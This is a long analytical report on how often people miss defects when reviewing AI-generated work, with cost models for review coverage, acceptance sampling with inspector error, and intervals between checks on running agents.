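All of these mistakes came from AI models that are now old. The assertions Kaufman and Murali studied came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the browser agent ran on GPT-4o and then GPT-5. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. We don't know whether people find the remaining ones easier or harder to spot.

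### Physicians and other professionals

Physicians also miss errors when they review AI drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, a physician left two-thirds of these uncorrected. Each of the four got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician addressed all of them.

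In some ways this is the most realistic of the experiments, because the reviewers were experts doing a version of their normal work, and an error counted as caught only if it was gone when the message was sent. But the experiment used only four errors, and the six programming tasks show how much a miss rate can depend on which errors a researcher picks.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment and adds that physicians caught false statements and harmful omissions at roughly equal rates, about a quarter to a third of each. The paper also collects other published figures on how often people find omissions in medical text. In a 2026 study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues regard as an optimistic upper bound. In another study, by Shen and colleagues,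 twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words, averaging 61.8%. Their task was easier because a missing word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense, while a note that leaves out an allergy can still read normally.

The teaching experts in *EduPanel* also missed most of the planted errors, whether an error counted as caught when they doubted the AI system's assessment or only when they acted on that doubt. The experiments didn't include lawyers or accountants, who also sign off on AI drafts, so a law firm or an auditor would have to use a figure from another field.

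Tests of AI reviewers can't fill such gaps, because AI reviewers fail in different ways from people. Fox and colleagues gave AI models pairs of clinical notes that differed in a single fact. When the flawed note had an added or altered fact, the models scored it below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on how the researchers set up the review. When a fact was missing, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The physicians in Biro's experiment showed no such difference between missing facts and added or altered ones. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught 32% of the planted wrong figures when it could look up one figure per draft and all of them when it could look up nine. It therefore recognized every wrong figure it looked at, whereas several of the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* looked at a wrong figure and didn't see that it was wrong.

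### Confidence after a miss

Many teams let reviewers decide which items need a second opinion. This works only if reviewers feel less sure about the items they get wrong, and in these experiments they hardly did. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* gave 43 confidence ratings for code they had submitted with a silent defect, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Sending everything rated 3 or below to a second reader would have flagged only 9 of the 43 failures. Seeing their results after the first round barely changed participants' confidence, which went from an average of 4.17 to 4.09 on silent-defect tasks.

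The other studies had similar results. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, both when the assertion was right and when it was wrong. A poor explanatory comment made them more confident (4.25) than no comment (3.99). In the browser agent study, the new interface raised people's confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale when they accepted wrong answers. Among the physicians, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

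Asking how thoroughly someone checked may be more useful than asking how sure they are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 when they had fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. A rating is informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, because some people call everything thorough. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that people who have just found a defect naturally feel they checked well.

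The time figures have the same problem. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into understanding and repairing the defect, so a team can't use the gap to estimate how many more defects people would catch with more time. Still, it is reasonable to take a second look when someone reviews much faster than they usually do. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart activity, but neither reliably showed who had caught a defect.

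### Choosing a number

The five experiments can now go side by side. The third column matters because people report problems less readily when problems are rare.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Items with a defect | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 Python users | 67%, half of them silent | 61% (silent only) | Not reported |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 Python programmers | 50% | 51% | 26% |
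| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12 technology workers | 67% | 48% | 8% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology workers | 50% | 46% | 4% |
| Biro and colleagues, summarised by PcMED Project | 20 physicians | 22% | 67% | Not reported |

The highest miss rate comes from the experiment with the fewest defective items. The five experiments differ in too many other ways to show that rarity was the cause, but even that experiment's defect rate of 22% is more than five times the illustrative team's 4%. Live review also involves longer pieces of work than a single function or a short message, and nobody tells the reviewers that they are in a study of mistakes. These differences suggest that a team's real miss rate could be higher than those in the table.

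Other differences suggest that reviewers at work miss fewer defects than study participants do. The illustrative reviewer spends 15 minutes on each change, about three times as long as Kaufman and Murali's programmers spent on an assertion. Reviewers at work also know their own codebase or patients, and may have to deal with the consequences of a miss. It is hard to say which set of differences has the larger effect. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks and that researchers know little about how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

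There seems to be no published figure for how many defects people miss across a whole deployment of an AI system. A study by Bergman and colleagues, described by Fox and colleagues, shows how hard it would be to obtain one. Clinicians in the study flagged errors in 6.2% of AI-written clinical notes from five countries, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians missed at least three-quarters of the faulty notes. If the clinicians were right, most of the automated flags were false alarms. Asking more experts may not settle which was right, because in related work ten clinicians agreed only modestly on which of an automated reviewer's flags were genuine.

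A team with no data of its own can reasonably start by assuming that reviewers miss 60% of defects, then try 45% and 75%. Under full review, the illustrative team would let through 24 of its 40 weekly defects at 60%, 18 at 45% and 30 at 75%. If a team would make the same decision at all three rates, it can go ahead without waiting for the seeding results. It should also vary the 5% false-alarm rate, since the experiments range from 4% to 26%. A team that knows which kinds of defect worry it most should try a much higher miss rate for those that are hard to see, because 11 of 12 programmers let the Conflicts error through.

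## Deciding whether to review and what share

Once a team has a range for its miss rate, it can work out whether reviewing finished work repays the time. Each review costs k, the reviewer's time. When the reviewer flags a sound item, the team also loses F, the time spent on the false alarm. When the reviewer catches a defect, the team saves L. On average, a review pays when

p(1 − β)L > k + (1 − p)αF

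The left side is the chance that the item is defective and the reviewer notices, multiplied by the saving. The right side is the cost of the review, plus the chance that the item is sound but the reviewer flags it, multiplied by the time wasted.

For the illustrative team, the left side is 0.04 × 0.4 × 600, or 9.6 minutes, and the right side is 15 + 0.96 × 0.05 × 30, or 16.44 minutes, so the average review loses almost 7 minutes. Reviewing all 1,000 changes takes 274 hours a week, including time spent on false alarms, and saves 160, so the team would save 114 hours a week by reviewing nothing. That conclusion depends heavily on the invented saving of 600 minutes, and even a small risk of a very severe defect can reverse it.

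### The break-even defect rate

Solving the same inequality for p gives the defect rate at which review starts to pay:

break-even p = (k + αF) / ((1 − β)L + αF)

If a reviewer caught every defect but raised the same false alarms, review would break even at a defect rate of 16.5 / 601.5, or 2.7%. With a 60% miss rate, the break-even defect rate rises to 16.5 / 241.5, or 6.8%. The team's actual defect rate is 4%, so review is worthwhile only if reviewers miss less than about 31% of defects.

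None of the five experiments on people checking AI work found a miss rate that low. The team would make the same decision at miss rates of 45%, 60% and 75%, so it could decide before its seeding results arrived. A higher false-alarm rate would strengthen the case against review. If the reviewer flagged 26% of sound changes, as Kaufman and Murali's programmers did with sound assertions, the miss rate would have to be below about 6% to justify review.

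Ignoring misses can therefore lead to the wrong policy as well as the wrong forecast. If the illustrative team assumed that its reviewers missed nothing, it would review everything and expect to gain 126 hours a week, but it would lose 114. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* investigates this kind of penalty, the extra cost of using a plan designed for error-free inspection when inspectors make errors.

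A team that already reviews a random share of its work can check whether reviewing is worth its cost without knowing p or β, because p(1 − β) is the number of confirmed catches per review. At the illustrative costs, 1,000 reviews with 48 false alarms need at least 28 confirmed catches to cover their cost, but the team gets only 16. The team still needs the miss rate, β, to estimate how many defects escape or to predict what a better reviewer would achieve.

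### Why the cheapest choice is all or nothing

It might seem sensible to compromise by reviewing half the changes. But if the average review loses time, 500 of them simply lose half as much as 1,000. At coverage f, the expected cost per item is

pL + f[k + (1 − p)αF − p(1 − β)L]

The part in square brackets is the net number of hours that one review adds to the total. It is the same at every level of coverage, so the total is lowest at zero coverage if it is positive and at 100% coverage if it is negative. The table shows the illustrative team's total weekly hours, counting reviews, false alarms and 10 hours for each escaped defect.

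| Coverage | Reviewer misses 60% | Reviewer misses none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 400 |
| 50% | 457 | 337 |
| 100% | 514 | 274 |

The best-known version of this result concerns parts arriving at a factory. *Calidad, Productividad y Competitividad* (Deming, 1989), the Spanish edition of the 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, compares the cost of inspecting a part with the cost of repairing a finished product that fails because of a defective part. The break-even defect rate is the first cost divided by the second. If even the worst delivery will be below that rate, the factory should inspect nothing, and if even the best will be above it, the factory should inspect everything. When the defect rate varies only by chance around a stable average, the factory need only compare that average with the break-even rate.

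In one of Deming's examples, a television manufacturer spent 30 cents testing each incoming circuit, although only one or two in 10,000 were defective. Finding a bad circuit later cost 100 times as much, so testing saved money only if more than 1% were defective, and the manufacturer was wasting almost 30 cents per circuit. In another example, a company inspected 65 of every 1,000 aluminium pieces that it made into computer disks. With no visual inspection, the cost per piece would have been 40 cents, including later losses. The company's plan lowered that only to about 39 cents, while inspecting every piece would have lowered it to 20 cents.

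The basic rule assumes perfect inspection, and its break-even is k/L, which would be 2.5% for the illustrative team. The rule also assumes that the factory tests every finished product, so it always finds a defective part before the customer gets it. An AI team's escaped defects go into use, so L has to cover the consequences. If a later test would catch some of these defects, L is smaller.

Another of Deming's examples shows how much the assumption of perfect inspection matters. Checking a bank transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 had an error. The break-even error rate was one in 2,000, so he recommended checking every transaction. But he warned that a checker may find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the checker finds half, the break-even rate doubles to one in 1,000, the same error rate he used, and checking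 everything is no longer clearly worthwhile.

The all-or-nothing result still holds when inspectors make errors, as long as the error rates stay the same at every level of coverage. Duffuaa and Khan's model of repeated inspection uses the same three costs of inspection, false acceptance and false rejection. Deming also counts the cost of both kinds of error when he compares a cheap test with a trusted one. He suggests putting 200 parts through both tests, then adding the cost of the defective parts the cheap test accepts and the good parts it rejects to the cost of that test.

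A reviewer with a poor catch rate can still be worth using if reviews take little staff time. Suppose an automated reviewer took one minute of staff time per change, missed 80% of defects and flagged 5% of sound changes. Each review would save an average of 4.8 minutes and use 2.44, including time spent on false alarms. Checking every change would save the illustrative team about 39 hours a week overall, even though the automated reviewer missed more defects than the human one.

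### Reasons to review only some of the work

The all-or-nothing result holds only when the defect rate is known and constant. Reviewers then learn nothing useful about the next change from reviewing the current one. Deming says that when a process is stable, using a sample to decide whether to inspect the rest is no better than tossing coins.

If the defect rate is uncertain, the team can learn more about it by reviewing some of the changes. Suppose the illustrative team thinks that p is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. If it had to choose one policy for good, it should review nothing, because the average of 6% is below the break-even of 6.8%. But if p is 10%, full review would gain about 127 hours a week. Reviewing 200 changes first would take about 7 hours more than it saved, on average. The team would confirm about 8 defects in those changes if p were 10% and only 1 or 2 if it were 2%,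 which is usually enough to tell the two cases apart.

The answer can also go out of date, for instance when the team switches to a new AI model. Deming insists that a factory with a policy of no inspection should still gather information by looking at what arrives, perhaps skipping some deliveries. For the illustrative team, reviewing 50 random changes a week would take just under 6 hours more than it saves. Near the break-even point, where the choice makes little difference to cost, Deming would inspect everything because that gathers information fastest.

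Limited hours also lead to partial coverage. If the defect rate were 10%, every review would be worth doing, but a team with 100 reviewing hours could read only 400 of its 1,000 changes. Each review would save almost 23 minutes, after allowing for false alarms, and take 15 minutes of reading. Extra hours would therefore be worth about one and a half times their normal cost, so overtime at that rate would roughly break even.

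The best reason for partial coverage is that some items are riskier than others. In an exercise in Deming about a product made of many different parts, the cheapest plan is to apply the break-even test to each kind of part separately, which means inspecting every part of some kinds and none of the others.

The illustrative team could do the same if it could sort its changes by risk. Suppose 200 of the weekly changes affect payments or access permissions and 12% of those are defective, while only 2% of the other 800 are. The overall defect rate is still 4%. Reviewing just the 200 risky changes would gain about 42 hours a week, whereas reviewing the other 800 would lose about 156. The 200 reviews would catch between 9 and 10 defects on average, compared with about 3 if the team chose 200 changes at random.

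The choice of which changes to review should depend on the time saved by catching a defect and the miss rate as well as the defect rate, because all three can differ between changes. At a defect rate of 4%, a change is worth reviewing if catching a defect in it would save more than about 17 hours. Some risky changes aren't worth reviewing because the reviewer would rarely notice the defect. If reviewers missed 11 defects out of 12, as programmers did with the code that merged back-to-back classes, a change would be worth reviewing only if its defect rate were above 32%. These changes probably need a different safeguard, such as a test for that specific fault.

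All of this applies to finished items, not to work that is still running.

### How much review a quality target requires

Some teams have to keep escaped defects below a fixed share of their output, whether or not the reviews pay for themselves. Call the permitted share t. Setting the escaped share p[1 − f(1 − β)] equal to t and solving for coverage gives

f = (1 − t/p) / (1 − β)

The illustrative team has to remove a quarter of its defects to reduce the share of defective changes from 4% to at most 3%. A perfect reviewer could do that by reading 25% of the changes, but a reviewer who catches 40% of defects has to read 0.25 / 0.4, or 62.5%. This reviewer can't meet a 2% target even by reading every change, because 2.4% of changes would still have defects.

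The next table compares these targets with the cheapest policy. The defect rate is 4% throughout, and only the miss rate changes.

| Miss rate | Break-even defect rate | Cheapest coverage | Coverage for at most 3% | Coverage for at most 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 3.4% | 100% | 31% | 63% |
| 40% | 4.6% | 0% | 42% | 83% |
| 60% | 6.8% | 0% | 62.5% | Unreachable |
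| 75% | 10.9% | 0% | 100% | Unreachable |
| 90% | 26.8% | 0% | Unreachable | Unreachable |

As the reviewer gets worse, a team with a target has to review more until the target is out of reach, while a team that wants the lowest total cost should eventually stop reviewing. Two managers who agree about every number can therefore react to the same bad seeding result in opposite ways, so they should agree on their aim before they discuss coverage. For a team with a target, improving the catch rate may take less time than adding reviews, depending on how much longer each review would take.

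A target also makes the required coverage sensitive to changes in the AI system. If the illustrative team's defect rate rose from 4% to 5%, the coverage needed to meet its 3% target would rise from 62.5% to 100%. At 6%, the team would miss the target even if it reviewed everything.

Factories have long used sampling plans built around quality targets. Deming explains that one well-known set, the Dodge-Romig tables, minimises the inspection needed to reach a chosen level of quality. He disliked the approach, writing that a company that buys parts with a 3% limit on defects is telling its supplier that it wants three bad parts in every hundred. A target for average quality also allows some customers to receive far more than their share of the bad parts.

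His complaint applies to AI work too, because a 3% target counts a misspelt label and a leaked password equally. Choosing a target also implies a judgment about how much time stopping a defect is worth. At 62.5% coverage, the illustrative team spends about 171 hours a week to stop 10 defects, or roughly 17 hours each. The target makes sense only if stopping a defect is worth at least that much time.

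### Defects with unknown or catastrophic costs

The main objection to the break-even rule is that nobody knows L. Ten hours may be a reasonable estimate for an ordinary bug, but a defect that exposes customers' medical records could do thousands of times as much damage. If the average is unknown, a calculation that ends in "review nothing" may be less precise than it looks.

Deming himself gives this objection some support. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), he wrote that no dollar value can be placed on a customer's unhappiness or on the future business lost over a defective item. He suspected that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on cost-benefit analysis in 1949, they would have rejected statistical quality control or still been studying it. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), Baudin accepts the logic of Deming's formula but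 doubts that the cost of accepting a defective part is easy to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

The team can calculate how large L would have to be to change the decision without knowing its exact value. With a 60% miss rate, L would have to be 16.44 / 0.016, or 1,028 minutes, which is the same 17 hours per defect. People who can't say how much time the team loses to an average defect may still be confident that it is well above or well below 17 hours. If they aren't, they should treat the decision as a close one. Duffuaa and Khan similarly recommend varying the uncertain inputs to see how their model's results change.

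The objection is partly right. Suppose one defect in 1,000 leads to a disaster, and the reviewer catches that kind as often as any other. If the disaster would cause a loss of more than about 7,100 hours, or three to four years of one person's work, the illustrative team should review everything. A serious data leak could easily do that much damage. L should therefore be the average loss per defect, including rare disasters, which may be far higher than the loss from a typical defect. The threshold also depends on how often the reviewer misses those particular defects. If the reviewer catches only 10% of them, the loss from a disaster has to reach about 28,500 hours before review is worthwhile.

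The calculation is much less useful when the team can't say whether one defect in 1,000 or one in a million leads to a disaster. The threshold is 7,100 hours in the first case and 7.1 million in the second. The team can state its guess and ask people who know the system to challenge it, but the calculation provides no evidence of how often defects cause disasters. If the team sets a quality target instead, it still has to make that guess when choosing the target.

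Some people would say that certain harms are so bad that no saving in review time could justify them. If L is treated as unlimited, review is worthwhile whenever the reviewer has any chance of catching the defect. But full review would still be a weak safeguard. With 40 defects a week and one disaster per 1,000 defects, the illustrative team would have about two disasters a year without review and 1.25 with it. If even one disaster is unacceptable, the team has to make defects rarer or limit the damage a defective change can do, for example by releasing it to a few users first and keeping a way to undo it.

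## Judging a batch from a reviewed sample

Reviews catch defects and also provide evidence about the items nobody read. A team can review a random sample of the week's changes and use the result to decide whether to release the rest. Factories call this acceptance sampling. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) apply it to the labels that people attach to AI training data. They say the US military first used it to judge equipment on delivery. Acceptance sampling is useful only when the defect rate is uncertain or varies between batches.

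### Sample size and acceptance number

*How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines the simplest plan by two numbers, the sample size n and the acceptance number c. The team reviews n randomly chosen items and accepts the batch if at most c are defective. Otherwise it rejects the batch, which could mean reviewing everything in it.

The acceptance curve gives the chance that a batch will pass at each true defect rate p. For a batch much larger than the sample, the chance is

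P(accept) = sum, from d = 0 to c, of C(n, d) × p^d × (1 − p)^(n − d)

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d items from n. To design a plan, the team picks a low defect rate at which batches should nearly always pass and a higher one at which they should nearly always fail. Klie and colleagues describe how to find n and c from there. Starting with c = 0, the team works out the largest sample that still passes enough good batches and the smallest that stops enough bad ones. If the smallest is no larger than the largest, it will do as the sample size. If not, the team raises c by one and tries again.

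A real reviewer can miss defects and flag sound items, so the formula uses the apparent defect rate, p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α, instead of p. The table shows how this affects an example plan from Khan and Duffuaa with a sample of 150 and an acceptance number of 5.

| True defect rate | Perfect reviewer | Misses 60% | Misses 60%, flags 5% of sound items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 1% | over 99% | over 99% | 18% |
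| 2% | 92% | over 99% | 14% |
| 4% | 44% | 97% | 8% |
| 6% | 11% | 85% | 4% |
| 8% | 2% | 65% | 2% |

If reviewers miss defects but raise no false alarms, a batch that is 8% defective passes 65% of the time, compared with 2% if they make no errors. Adding the illustrative team's false alarms makes the chance of passing nearly the same at every defect rate. Most batches then fail, including 77% of flawless ones, so the team learns very little from the result.

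*The economic effects of inspector error on attribute sampling plans* (Bennett, Case and Schmidt, 1974), an early study of what such mistakes cost, compared the best plans with and without inspector error. Khan and Duffuaa found that false alarms have the opposite effect to misses, sending more batches to full inspection, which takes more work but lets fewer defects through. They recommend building the inspectors' average error rates into the plan. If the illustrative team used the plan above and fully reviewed each rejected batch of 1,000 changes, it would waste an average of about 179 hours per flawless batch.

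### The zero-defect plan

Many people's instinct is to accept a batch only if the sample is completely clean, which means setting c to zero. If there are no false alarms, the chance of n clean reviews in a row is [1 − p(1 − β)]^n. For 95% confidence that the defect rate is below p, that chance has to be at most 5%, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln[1 − p(1 − β)]

To show that the defect rate is below 5%, a perfect reviewer needs 59 clean items, and a reviewer who misses 60% of defects needs 149. For low defect rates, n is roughly 3 / [p(1 − β)], so halving the catch rate doubles the required sample. If the team stopped at 59 items with the second reviewer, a batch that was 5% defective would pass 30% of the time. From 59 clean reviews, the team could conclude only that the defect rate was below about 12%.

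Veterinary surveys use the same formula to show that a country is free of a disease. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* plans a blood-test survey to detect this cattle disease if at least 3.5% of herds have it. The report assumes that the test catches 80% of infections, so the survey needs 106 herds instead of the 85 it would need with a perfect test. An early field study in Bulgaria found a catch rate of only 59%, which would require 144 herds, but later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75% to 80%.

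### Allowing for false alarms

The zero-defect plan can reject most flawless batches when reviewers raise false alarms. If the illustrative reviewer flags 5% of sound changes, the chance of no flags in 149 sound changes is 0.95^149, so a flawless batch passes about once in 2,000 tries. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would pass only 22% of the time. *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors* (Chattinnawat, 2013) similarly found that inspection errors of just 1% greatly reduce the chance of acceptance. It also reports that using the apparent defect rate in the formula overstates this chance, compared with an exact calculation for a batch of limited size.

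One solution is to raise the acceptance number to leave room for false alarms. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* (Handali and Pawitan, 2012) does this for surveys of pork tapeworm infection. The test it uses gives a false positive for 4% of healthy people. To be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of people are infected, a survey of 500 must find fewer than 15 positives. But 500 healthy people would produce 20 false positives on average, so a region with no infections would pass only 15% of the time. Raising that pass rate to 80% takes about 5,000 tests.

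The illustrative team would have a similar problem. To show that the defect rate is below 5%, with an 80% chance that a flawless batch passes, it would need about 1,200 reviews, which is more than a week's output, and would allow up to 66 flags. The plan also depends on knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, a batch that was 5% defective would pass about 35% of the time instead of 5%. Handali and Pawitan likewise warn that overestimating false positives sets the limit too high, so officials may declare an infected region clean.

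It's usually better to check each flag again and count only confirmed defects. Both disease papers recommend following up positive results. For the illustrative team, 149 reviews of sound changes would produce 7 or 8 false alarms, and the whole exercise would take about 41 hours, compared with 300 for the larger plan. But the second check has to be accurate. If it wrongly dismissed one real catch in ten, the overall catch rate would fall from 40% to 36% and the plan would need 165 clean items.

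Teams can also save work by deciding after each item whether to keep checking. Klie and colleagues tried this on a collection of labelled sentences, 6.4% of which contained errors. Under their stricter quality standard, a fixed sample took 585 checks, while deciding after each sentence took an average of 92. Their calculations don't allow for mistakes by the checker.

### How many clean reviews justify stopping

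The zero-defect plan can also help a team decide when to stop reviewing an AI system. Suppose the illustrative team switches to a new AI model, and each defect caught in its 200 weekly changes to payments and permissions would save 81 hours instead of 10. Reviewing those changes would break even at a defect rate of about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that the new model's defect rate is lower than that, the team must review 351 items without finding a defect if reviewers catch every defect, or 880 if they miss 60% of defects. Reviewing 880 items would take more than four weeks and about 242 hours, including time spent on false alarms.

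The team also has to allow for uncertainty about its miss rate. If seeding has placed that rate between 50% and 70%, the team needs between 704 and 1,174 clean reviews, and the cautious choice is the higher figure. Certifying the same defect rate for a hard-to-see kind that reviewers miss 11 times out of 12 would take about 4,200 clean reviews, and no number is enough for a kind they always miss.

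These figures hold only if each change is separate evidence, but an AI agent that misunderstands one task may get ten related changes wrong. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains how to adjust for animals that come from the same herd. The sample size grows by a factor of 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items taken from each group and ρ measures how alike items in the same group are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With ten changes per task and a ρ of 0.05, the 880 reviews become 1,276. Reviewing only one change from each task avoids this increase.

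A good AI system can still fail. At a true defect rate of 0.2%, less than a quarter of the limit, about half of all attempts to reach 880 reviews would end with a confirmed defect. But allowing repeated attempts also makes a bad system more likely to pass. A system exactly at the 0.85% limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so ten attempts would give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. Systems with much higher defect rates tend to fail quickly. If the rate were still 4%, the reviewer would catch the first defect after 62 or 63 reviews on average.

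If the illustrative team's confirmed catches fell from 16 a week to 8, the defect rate might have halved, or the miss rate might have risen from 60% to 80%. Teams may be more inclined to stop when catches fall, so the team should keep planting seeded defects throughout the count to check the miss rate. If reviewers start to miss 80% of the seeded defects, the team needs about 1,760 clean reviews instead of 880.

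The sample must also contain enough items where the error being measured could occur. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated code, used AI models to decide which papers to include. An engineer who hadn't seen the models' decisions then rechecked random samples. One sample had 322 records, but the engineer would have included only 53 of them, and only those could have been wrongly excluded. The models had excluded 2 of the 53 (3.8%), but with so few relevant records, the true rate could be as high as 13%.

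An AI reviewer can reduce how much people need to read. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that an AI system rate every item while people rate a carefully chosen subset. The better the AI ratings predict the human ones, the fewer human ratings the team needs. But the method estimates how people would have rated all the items, so it doesn't correct for defects that people miss.

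The size of the batch hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so reading a tiny share of the work can be enough. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic's staff review about 50 transcripts each week from the roughly 100,000 that its AI monitors flag, and that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts. Reading only flagged transcripts provides no direct evidence about the ones the monitors passed. If staff read 50 random transcripts a week instead, they would reach 880 in about 18 weeks.

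Sampling doesn't help with very rare disasters. If reviewers miss 60% of defects, it would take about 7.5 million clean reviews to show that fewer than one item in a million contains a particular defect.

### Several inspectors on one sample

Some manufacturers of aircraft parts and luxury goods have several people inspect the same sample. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) gives acceptance curves for such plans. Its example is a fashion company that receives garments in lots of 15. Five inspectors independently examine the same three garments, and the company accepts the lot if no more than one is defective. The inspectors and their error rates are fictitious.

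The result depends mainly on how the company combines the inspectors' judgments. In the middle of three scenarios, individual inspectors flag between 6% and 30% of good garments and miss between 5.5% and 44.5% of defective ones. With a majority vote on each garment, the group flags only about 4% of good garments and misses about 7% of defective ones, and the acceptance curve stays close to a perfect inspector's. If a garment counts as good only when all five inspectors pass it, the group flags 66% of good garments, and a flawless lot passes only about 26% of the time. Voting on each garment gives much the same result as having each inspector judge the whole lot before the vote.

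Maisano and colleagues recommend majority voting as a robust choice, but it works badly for reviewers who miss more than half of defects. If five reviewers each miss 60%, a majority vote misses 68%, which is worse than one reviewer alone. Investigating a change whenever anyone flags it makes more sense for such a group. The group would then miss about 8% of defects, although it would flag 23% of sound changes. These figures assume that reviewers err independently. Maisano and colleagues concede that inspectors may tend to misjudge the same type of flaw, in which case the group would miss more.

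Even if the reviewers' errors are independent, having all five read the same changes is an inefficient way to judge a batch. To show that the defect rate is below 5%, counting only confirmed defects, each reviewer would need to read 64 changes, for a total of 320 readings. If they split the sample so that each change had one reader, 149 readings would be enough.

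## Choosing the time between checks on a running agent

Batch sampling suits work that waits in a queue, but an AI agent that is still running can delete files or send messages before there is a batch to review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to assess agents during a run, because mistakes can be serious or irreversible and reviewing the output alone doesn't reliably catch them. The team therefore has to choose the time between checks, T. The miss rate affects T differently from how it affects coverage, because a later check may catch what an earlier one missed.

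Maintenance engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. In their delay-time models, a machine develops a hidden defect, keeps running for a while, then fails. *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities* (2019) defines the delay time as the period between the defect and the failure, and traces these models to Christer (1982) and Christer and Waller (1984). An inspection helps only if it falls within that period and finds the defect. For an agent, the equivalent period is the damage window, D, after which nobody can undo the harm.

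Some errors have no such deadline but do more harm every hour until someone finds them. These are the easier case, though they need a different calculation. All the calculations here assume that misses are independent, so a reviewer who misses an error once is just as likely to catch it at the next check. If reviewers tend to miss the same error repeatedly, extra checks are less useful.

### Harm that grows until someone finds the error

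Suppose an agent that updates a company's sales reports starts using the wrong exchange rate. Each hour it continues adds 60 minutes of corrections. The agent makes one error like this per 100 hours of running, and each check takes 15 minutes. These figures are illustrative, like those for the code-review team.

An error can start at any point between two checks, so the next check is half an interval away on average. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same figure, T/2, for the mean time that a fault goes undetected under perfect periodic inspection. Each miss adds a full interval. A reviewer with a catch rate of 1 − β needs 1/(1 − β) checks on average to find the error, and every check after the first adds T:

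mean time undetected = T/2 + T[1/(1 − β) − 1] = T[1/(1 − β) − 1/2]

A reviewer who misses an error in 60% of checks needs an average of 2.5 checks to find it, and the error lasts an average of 2T, where T is the time between checks. With a perfect reviewer, it would last an average of T/2, a quarter as long.

Let k be the cost of a check, λ the number of errors per hour and h the harm that an error does per hour. The total cost per hour of running is then

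k/T + λhT[1/(1 − β) − 1/2]

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives a square-root rule:

best T = √(k / (λh[1/(1 − β) − 1/2]))

| Miss rate | Best interval (hours) | Mean time undetected (hours) | Total cost (minutes per hour of running) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 60% | 3.5 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
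| 90% | 1.6 | 15.4 | 18.5 |

A team whose reviewer misses 60% of errors should check twice as often as one with a perfect reviewer. The extra checks only partly make up for the misses, because errors still last twice as long and the total cost is still twice as high.

Because of the square root, the best interval changes slowly. If the agent made errors four times as often, the team would only need to halve the interval. Mistakes in choosing T also waste fairly little time. A team that assumed a perfect reviewer and checked every 7.1 hours, when the true miss rate was 60%, would lose 10.6 minutes per hour instead of 8.5, or 25% more. For finished changes, assuming a perfect reviewer could reverse which policy looks best.

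Computer scientists use much the same rule to decide how often a long calculation should save its progress. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives Young's formula for the best period as √(2Cμ) + C, where C is the time a save takes and μ is the mean time between errors. If saving took 15 minutes and errors came every 100 hours, the square root would again be 7.1 hours. The numbers match because, after an error, the computer must repeat every hour of work done since the last save.

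The square-root rule is an approximation, and it fails when a check costs a lot compared with an error. Leung (2005), in *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals*, gives examples for a machine that earns $1,000 a day, fails once per 100 days on average and costs $5,000 to replace. When an inspection costs $100, the exact best interval is 4.66 days and the rule gives about 4.6. When an inspection costs $90,000, the exact best interval is about 468 days but the rule gives only 138. A team can trust the rule when the interval it gives is much shorter than the average time between errors, as it is for the agent.

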